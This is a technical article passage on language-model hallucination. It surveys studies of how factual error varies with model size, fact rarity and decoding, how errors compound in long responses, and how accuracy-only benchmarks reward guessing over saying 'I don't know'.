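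A typical prompt was a true sentence such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath." A program then picked out the named entities in the continuation, such as people, places and dates, and checked whether they appeared in the relevant Wikipedia article. The named-entity error is the share of these entities that did not appear there. Lee and colleagues compared top-p sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

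| Parameters | Error with top-p sampling | Error with greedy decoding | Repetition with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 63.7% | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 357M | 56.7% | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.3B | 52.4% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3B | 40.6% | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| 530B | 33.3% | 20.9% | 15.9% |

With both decoding methods, the error falls with each increase in model size, but roughly halving it takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. The choice of method matters about as much as a large increase in size. The 8.3B model with greedy decoding had a lower error than the 530B model with sampling. But greedy text is also very repetitive, which gives it fewer chances to introduce a wrong name.

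The measure is crude, because a name can be correct but missing from the article, or appear in the article but be attached to the wrong event. Its scores still correlated at −0.77 with the judgements of one careful fact-checker, though only at −0.46 with a majority vote that included two less practised ones. A stricter measure is the share of continuations that sentences from Wikipedia directly support. With sampling, this share rose from 0.9% for the smallest model to 11.8% for the largest.

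Lee and colleagues also added false prompts, such as a claim that drinking too much alcohol prevents cancer. These raised the error of every model, by 4 points for the smallest and 7 for the largest. A larger model may be better at identifying the type of text it is continuing, and so more likely to follow a false opening with more falsehoods. That fits the results on TruthfulQA, where larger models repeated more misconceptions even though they answered more ordinary factual questions correctly.

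Two types of error stood out in the 530B model's greedy text, where random sampling can't be the cause. One was the familiar mix-up of similar people, as when the model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who also writes romantic fiction. The other was invention, such as the claim that an actor's father was a Lutheran minister.

Part of the cause may be how developers prepare training text. They cut long documents into pieces, so a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" can end up in a piece that doesn't include the person's name. Lee and colleagues trained the 1.3B model further on Wikipedia, and its error did not fall (52.4% before, 52.5% after). When they put the article's title in front of every sentence, it fell to 34.4%. When they also had the model learn only from the second half of each sentence, where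 the specific facts tend to be, it fell to 31.6%. That is slightly lower than the unmodified 530B model's error with the same sampling, although the larger model still produced more statements that Wikipedia directly supported.

They adjusted the sampling as well, on the reasoning that the start of a sentence leaves many options open and the end often has only one true continuation. Their method shrinks the pool of tokens as the sentence goes on:

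pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here pₜ is the share of probability from which the program may draw the t-th token of a sentence. With p = λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first token comes from the top 90% of the probability, the second from the top 81%, and every token from the twelfth onwards from the top 30%. This sampling lowered the 1.3B model's error from 52.4% to 42.1% but made the text less varied. Combined with the changed training, it lowered the 530B model's error to 14.5%, less than half the original rate, without adding parameters.

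### How much knowledge fits into a parameter

To find out how many facts a model could hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up biographies of people who don't exist, so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn. They measured it in bits. A fact with D equally likely values carries log₂ D bits:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (the pronoun) | 2 | 1.0 |
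| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Total per person | | 47.6 |

A model can also partly learn a fact. If it gives the right city a probability of 0.5, it is one bit short, so it counts as having learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits that each model had learned, including those needed to recall which names exist, and divided the total by the model's number of parameters.

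The experiments used a slightly modernised GPT-2 in many sizes, from 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth, width and the type of fact made little difference. Storing the facts about ten million of these people takes 516 million bits (47.6 per person, plus 4 for the name), so a model needs roughly 260 million parameters.

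At this rate, GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters could hold all six facts about some 60 million people, if they held nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Models of that size haven't learned everything in Wikipedia, so capacity can't be the only limit.

Their other experiments suggest that capacity also depends on how often each fact appears and how much of the training text is junk. With 100 appearances of each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so storing facts about the same ten million people would take a model twice as large. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk and the useful facts appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. With 1,000 appearances, the loss was only a factor of 1.3.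 Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

Varied wording in the training data also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can memorise it word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about the person.

This fits GPT-2's results rather well. Its training text was a mixture in which few pages contained any particular fact, and nothing marked the reliable pages. But the experiments used small models and random, unrelated facts. Real facts can partly be predicted from one another (a person born in Lyon probably speaks French), so they should take less capacity to store.

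Other estimates of capacity differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites later work that puts it at about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database of simple statements, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. In all of these estimates, the number of facts a model can hold is roughly proportional to its size.

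### Facts that appear in few documents

Real training text repeats some facts thousands of times and others hardly at all. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared how often facts appeared in public training data with how accurately models trained on that data answered questions about them. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

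BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is noisy, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question, but the relationship was strong for every model tested.

People found rare questions slightly easier than common ones when they had the relevant text in front of them, so the questions' difficulty probably doesn't explain why models do worse on them. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, removed all the documents relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the training data), and trained it again from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant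 documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model had seldom answered those correctly either.

Making BLOOM larger improved its accuracy on rare facts only slowly. Kandpal and colleagues plotted its accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and found that it rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times BLOOM's size. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵.) A trend extended that far is not a reliable forecast, especially since other models of the same size have learned more from better text.

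*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) was more pessimistic. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better overall, but almost all of the improvement was on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of GPT-3 got 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, because the name alone gives a strong hint on certain questions, such as which country a place is in.

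The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that larger models improve slowly on rare facts, and Kandpal and colleagues saw this more clearly because they compared a wider range of sizes. The rise from fifteen to nineteen per cent in the other study is consistent with the same slow improvement over a narrower range.

Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't help much either. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that five times as much data would usually bring only small gains, because most of the new pages would cover the same subjects as the old ones. They ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. One of the five was OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with that of a web collection eight times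 its size.

Text that repeats rare facts in new words should help more. That would explain why text generated from Wikipedia so greatly improved an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to obscure questions.

### Size and topic together: 38 models and 8,913 references

In May 2026, Smith and colleagues combined model size and topic rarity in a single formula, based on tests of 38 models on scholarly references. They asked each model to list ten references for each of 24 topics, from energy (8.6 million publications) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32). This produced 8,913 references. References suit this test because a model can easily make them up and a program can check them against public catalogues.

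The program compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference with the catalogues. A match on a field counted for the model and a contradiction counted against it. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and year, the wrong journal and no identifier scores 0.6 out of 1. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by another language model's score for the reference's relevance to the topic.

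Some of the invented references were strange. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which 22 could be verified. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book with different years. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

The formula rests on 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

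quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It produces an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The best fit had α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. Putting in three sizes and three of the topics gives:

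| Topic | Publications | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The idea behind the formula is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, where they interfere. Frequent concepts leave a stronger signal and larger networks have less interference, so a small model loses rare facts in the noise first. Smith and colleagues present this as motivation for the curve, which they don't claim to have derived.

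The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone explains 42%, and the topic adds 18%. Much of the rest must come from how developers trained the models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although they are the same size. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 and 0.45.

### How much rarity a larger model can offset

In the middle range, where the curve is nearly straight, each factor has a simple slope. Quality rises by 0.224 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and by 0.080 for every tenfold increase in publications. A tenfold larger model therefore offsets a topic that is rarer by a factor of

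10^(0.224 / 0.080) = 10^2.8 ≈ 630

or about 600 times. This is only a rough figure, because the two slopes come from different fits. The first describes the Llama models alone and the second all 16. The coefficients of the single formula give 10^(1.48 / 0.46), or roughly 1,650.

By either figure, a topic ten times rarer would need a model only about twice as large, which is hard to reconcile with the enormous sizes that Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated. The discrepancy probably arises because S counts publications rather than training text. A field with a thousandth as many papers doesn't necessarily have papers that are mentioned a thousandth as often on the web. Its few standard works may be quite well known, and a model asked for ten references can choose those.

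The citation counts support this, since the larger model recalled less famous papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405B version recalled had a median of 806.

There are other reasons for caution. Smith co-founded the company that makes the reference checker, although his co-authors handled the human validation, which agreed with the checker on 94.4% of ratings. Each model was trained differently, so the study can't separate the effects of size and data as cleanly as the GPT-3 series does. The study also covers only scholarly references in English, which may be more common in training text than most other facts.

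### Rare facts at the largest sizes

The largest model of known size in the study was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-2. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model had to find ten good references on a topic with only 32 publications in the catalogue. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 review of such failures, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that scaling has raised average performance but errors on rare knowledge persist.

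For common facts, then, scale has fixed most of the inaccuracy seen in GPT-2's samples. GPT-3's scores rose steadily when only the number of parameters changed, and the largest models now make few mistakes on subjects covered in thousands of documents. An error like claiming that Janet Yellen could appoint the Federal Reserve chair is weak evidence about the accuracy of models of today's size.

Larger models also learn rarer facts, but each further gain takes a much larger increase in size than the last. A model may need many times the parameters to learn a fact that appears in only a handful of documents, and it usually takes fewer resources to add text that repeats the fact in different words. If the fact appears nowhere in the training text, as with the birthdays behind the singleton-rate bound, more parameters don't help. Average scores mix common and rare questions, so they don't show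 that the same model can be reliable on climate change but wrong more often than right about rural schools.

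## How one error leads to more in long text

A missing fact can lead a model to make more than one false claim. Once the model has written something false, it predicts every later token from that falsehood as well as from the user's prompt. Its training text was written almost entirely by people, who mostly stay consistent with what they have already said. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to stay consistent with its own mistakes too.

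Suppose Ruth Alder, an invented doctor, was born in 1901, qualified at 24 in 1925, and died in 1971 at 70. A model has learned most of this, but it gives 1901 a probability of only 0.5, and the program draws 1911 instead. The biography might then read: "Ruth Alder was born in 1911. She qualified as a doctor at 24, in 1935, and died in 1971 at the age of 60."

The model was right that she qualified at 24 and died in 1971. But after the program drew 1911 as her birth year, the dates and ages that fit were 1935 for the year she qualified and 60 for her age at death. One wrong date led to two more false claims, so three of the five are wrong. If the program had drawn 1901, the same model would probably have got all five right.

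A model has to be fairly coherent for one error to lead to more. GPT-2 had Captain Dall join the army at about seven, so it evidently wasn't tracking his age. Larger models keep dates more consistent, which is a reason to suspect that they compound errors more.

Errors compound only if one error makes later claims less reliable. Otherwise they just accumulate, and a longer text is more likely to contain an error somewhere even if its last claim is as reliable as its first.

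### False explanations that models could recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, a prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Has this US state ever had a senator who attended this college? (Always no.)
- Given these 12 flights, can you get from one city to another? (Always no.)

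Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards. But they can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, too little to work out whether a large number is prime. So the first word was often a guess, and any explanation supporting a wrong guess had to contain something false. GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked about 13 separately, GPT-4 no longer treated 13 as a factor of 9677.

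ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In the version published in 2024, Llama-2-70B-chat recognised 94%.

Many of these claims therefore came from supporting an earlier answer rather than from missing knowledge. The exact percentages are less reliable. A model that tended to say "no" would have failed the original questions about primes, then seemed to recognise its errors, because "no" was always the right answer when the follow-up question asked about made-up factors of a prime. The questions were also chosen to provoke early guesses, and most sentences in a biography don't have to justify the one before.

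### Errors by position in the response

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether errors compound more in larger models. The study used 11 models from three families (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3), with reasoning turned off. The models wrote about 64 people from FActScore, 401 topics from an extended version of LongFact, and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, which collects things users had asked chatbots about. Anthropic's Claude checked their claims against web pages.

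Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to each model's results:

ln(odds that a claim is supported) = a + b × position + r

Position runs from 0 at the start of a response to 1 at the end, and r allows for some responses being more accurate throughout. The relative rise in errors is the difference between the error rates at the end and the start, divided by the rate at the start. These are the results for Qwen3 on FActScore, where the last two columns follow from the two before them:

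| Parameters | Supported claims | Error rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Error rate at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.7% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| 1.7B | 13.4% | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 5.2 |
| 4B | 28.1% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 25.7 |
| 8B | 47.5% | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 26.8 |
| 14B | 67.2% | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 20.1 |
| 32B | 65.1% | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 31.7 |

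The table shows nearly the opposite of Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, if "reliable" has its ordinary meaning. Within a single response, the 32B model's error rate rises from 13.8% to 13.8% × (1 + 2.296) = 45.5%, a serious decline in accuracy. But the 0.6B model is wrong 97.0% of the time from the start. Even at its worst, the 32B model makes fewer than half as many errors per claim as the 0.6B model at its best.

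The relative rise is also a poor way to compare these models. An error rate can't go above 100%, so the 0.6B model's could have risen by at most 3.1%, and the 32B model's by at most 625%. The paper's most striking number, a 39-fold growth in deterioration, compares the 32B model's rise of 229.6% with the 1.7B model's 5.8%, but the 1.7B model's error rate could have risen by at most 11%.

Measured in percentage points, the rise shows no steady trend from 4B upwards. The slope b, which isn't limited by the ceiling, shows a similar pattern. From start to end, the odds that a claim is supported fall by a factor of 2.1 in the 0.6B model, 5.9 in the 4B model and 5.2 in the 32B model. The larger models therefore deteriorate more than the smallest, but the 32B model deteriorates no more than the 4B model, which is an eighth of its size.

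The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the relative rise is 150% to 309% for the 32B model and 67% to 187% for the 14B model, so the two overlap. A straight-line fit in the paper's appendix gives a 32B rise of 110.1%, less than half the main estimate. This part of the study used 64 biographies with about eight claims each.

Results differ across the other tests and model families. On the LongFact topics, Qwen3's relative rise grew from 13.9% for the smallest model to 152.8% for the largest, while supported claims rose from 37.1% to 75.2%. OLMo-3's relative rise on FActScore fell from 62.9% at 7B to 24.5% at 32B, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On WildHallucinations, Qwen3's supported claims peaked at 42.3% for the 14B model and dropped to 37.1% for the 32B. Accuracy mostly improved with size, but not at every step. Chakrabarti is the paper's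 only author, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### One unsupported claim after another

Chakrabarti also measured how often an unsupported claim follows another, in LongFact responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims:

| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
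| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The ratio rises with every increase in model size, but from 1.7B parameters upwards the difference hardly changes. The ratio keeps rising because errors after a supported claim become rarer.

Let x be the long-run share of unsupported claims in the 8B model's text, and assume that each claim depends only on the one before. A claim is unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one, so x = 0.50x + 0.29(1 − x), which gives x = 0.29 / 0.79, or about 37%. If an unsupported claim did not affect the next one, the share would be 29%. The effect of one error on the next therefore accounts for about 8 of the 37 points, or 21% of the errors. The same calculation gives 21% for the 4B model, 20% for the 1.7B and 6% for the 0.6B.

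Even this estimate may be too high, because neighbouring claims often concern the same subject. A model that has no information about someone's schooling will get the school, the town and the year wrong without any of these errors causing the others. Restricting the comparison to mixed responses removes only some of this effect.

Chakrabarti's own explanation uses a quantity called decoding risk. It is calculated from the smaller model's log probability for each possible token minus the larger model's. The average of these differences shows how far apart the two models are, and their variance is the decoding risk. From 1.7B to 14B, the variance rose from 31% to 49% of the mean squared difference. The variance itself shrank, and its share rose only because the average difference shrank faster.

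Chakrabarti tested for a causal effect by using the larger model to reduce this variance during text generation while keeping the average difference fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This drop is large, but Chakrabarti picked the best of several settings for each model afterwards, and the method relies on the larger model, which may be more accurate on the subject.

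A narrower experiment changed only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But Chakrabarti selected only cases where the second claim had been wrong, so almost any change to the sampling would have corrected some of them. In the 8B model, the claim after an unsupported one is supported half the time anyway.

### Running out of well-known facts

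A response can get less accurate towards the end without any error causing another. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of claims that were correct fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. As a relative increase, which is how Chakrabarti expresses it, the error rate rose 73%, from 5.5% to 9.5%.

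Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Earlier errors.** They falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the later sentences it was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the planted error.
- **The length of the preceding text.** They had GPT-4o write a section of fixed length about the person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Lengthening a section on early life from 100 to about 400 words lowered the career section's precision by only 0.24 points.
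- **A shortage of facts.** They compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts. Spreading the text over two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

They concluded that GPT-4o starts with the facts it has learned best and then has to use less certain details. This would also explain much of Chakrabarti's table. A 0.6B model has few reliable facts, so its accuracy can't fall far, while a 32B model can start with well-learned facts and then run out of them.

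The planted errors were rather harmless, however, since little else in Harrison Ford's life depends on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. A false factorisation, by contrast, follows directly from the wrong claim that a number isn't prime. Zhao's and Zhang's results are compatible if errors spread mainly to claims that depend on them. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that false content in summaries of long documents tends to come towards the end. Running out of stored facts is a less natural explanation for this, because the facts are in the prompt.

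### Planted errors and model size

Tasks with exact answers test more cleanly whether errors cause more errors. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models translate long DNA sequences by swapping A with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so one wrong letter need not lead to another. Yet when they edited the model's earlier output, adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely. Adding errors had the larger effect. Length also affected accuracy, but 95% of that effect came within the first 67 letters.

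Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked at size directly. Their models kept a running total, adding a number from a given list at each turn. The scoring judged each addition separately, so a wrong total didn't automatically make the next step wrong. When Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, and the more wrong answers they planted, the further it fell. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Larger models did complete more turns before their first mistake, so in practice they had fewer errors to build on. (Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect.)

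Larger models may be more easily misled, though this again depends on the measure. *PHRBench* (2026) put false statements into the prompts of science and coding questions, and the accuracy of 18 models was on average 7.7 points lower than with true statements. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss grew from 4.0 points at 1.5B to 8.0 at 72B, but every size lost about 15% of its correct answers. In Qwen3, the share of correct answers lost grew from 5% at 8B to 19% at 235B. The 235B model still scored higher with false statements (47.4%) than the 8B model did with true ones (46.0%).

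*Contextual Drag* (2026) found the reverse pattern when models were given failed attempts at a problem. Smaller open models repeated the old mistakes most in their new answers, and the strongest models repeated them less. Labelling an attempt as wrong generally didn't prevent this.

Errors can also spread across a conversation, because the model sees its earlier replies. In *HalluHard* (2026), false claims became more common in later turns on tasks that required citations, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. On coding tasks, false claims became less common in later turns. GPT-5 made fewer false claims than GPT-5 mini in every subject, and GPT-5 mini made fewer than GPT-5 nano.

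## Whether models guess or admit that they do not know

A model that has run out of well-known facts can stop or say that it doesn't know, instead of inventing more. Two models with the same gaps in their knowledge can therefore make very different numbers of false statements, depending on how often each one guesses. GPT-2 was not trained to decline questions, even though the probabilities it assigned to its answers were a useful guide to which ones were right.

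### Why a test of accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being correct. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If it answers "I don't know", its score is 0. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above zero, so a test of accuracy will usually rank a model that always guesses above an otherwise identical one that declines when its confidence is low.

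The paper that gave the lower bound on errors also makes this argument. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors, because the grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors.

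Developers use such scores to choose training methods and model versions. A method that makes a model decline to answer more often may lower its accuracy, and so seem to make the model worse.

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then a guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of

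q − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). The penalty therefore determines how sure a model should be before it answers:

| Penalty (L) | Answer only if more than | Expected score of a guess, 20% sure | Expected score of a guess, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −7.0 | −1.0 |

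(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in each question, because no single penalty suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. They also want popular existing tests to adopt the rule, since developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucination.

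### The same models with and without permission to guess

The follow-up paper has data on this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They asked the questions once with no mention of scoring, and once with a statement that only correct answers would count and the model should make its best guess:

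| Model | Told to guess? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from declining to answer, not from having less knowledge.

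The model had also been fairly sensible in declining to answer. The instruction made it answer about another 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about one in eleven of the new ones right.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule would affect a developer's choice. They took four leading models and added a simple check: the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree. The parameters stay the same. In this table the wrong answers are the difference between two published scores, so they may be a point out:

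| Model | Right | Right, with the check | Wrong | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, versions with the check did better at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the check picked the better of two answers instead of declining.)

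This is good evidence about which choice each score favours, but weaker evidence about what developers did, because it doesn't show that they turned down such methods for this reason. Stating the rules didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test was designed from the start to penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program running on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. Each has one short answer,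 such as the county that contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

The models get no documents, search or other tools. Their instructions tell them to be clear if they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton:

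- "24.8" is correct (c).
- "25" is partially correct (p), because it isn't precise enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect (i).
- A reply that it isn't certain without checking a source is an abstention (a).

With each letter standing for the number of such replies, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. It is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones, and also for one that declines everything. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of its answers are false. Two invented models show the difference on 100 questions:

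| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 30 |
| Partially correct | 2 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 48 | 21 |
| Abstained | 10 | 47 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 48 / 60 = 80% | 21 / 70 = 30% |
| Index | −8 | 9 |

Model A answers more questions correctly but scores 17 points lower on the index. If C is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then wrong answers make up H × (1 − C) of all questions, and the index is 100 × (C − H × (1 − C)). A missing accuracy, hallucination rate or index can therefore be calculated from the other two.

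The real results from November 2025 looked much like the invented ones. All the wrong-answer figures below, and every index except the 4.8, come from that formula:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
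| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

The "high" setting gives GPT-5 more time to reason. The highest index among the 36 models tested was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a better index because it declined to answer much more often.

These numbers exaggerate how often the models were wrong in everyday use, because the questions were chosen to be hard. The index can also be criticized because a model that declined every question would have come fourth, although no real model did this and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. The penalty of 1 also implies that a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, but the instructions don't state this. A model that answers when it is 40% sure therefore loses points under a rule it wasn't told, which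 is the problem Kalai and colleagues want to fix.

### What rises with size and what doesn't

Jackson and colleagues compared scores with parameter counts for models whose developers have released them for download. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall, and size alone predicted the index poorly. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better index than other models of similar or larger size. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), adds that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because of its 51% hallucination rate.

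It would be easy to conclude that larger models make as many false statements as smaller ones. That doesn't follow, because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails. Suppose a larger version of a model raises accuracy from 20% to 40% and leaves the hallucination rate at 70%:

- wrong answers fall from 0.7 × 80% = 56% of all questions to 0.7 × 60% = 42%
- the index rises from −36 to −2

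The larger model is no better at abstaining when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer less often. The smaller model could reach the same 42% without learning anything new if its hallucination rate fell to 52.5%.

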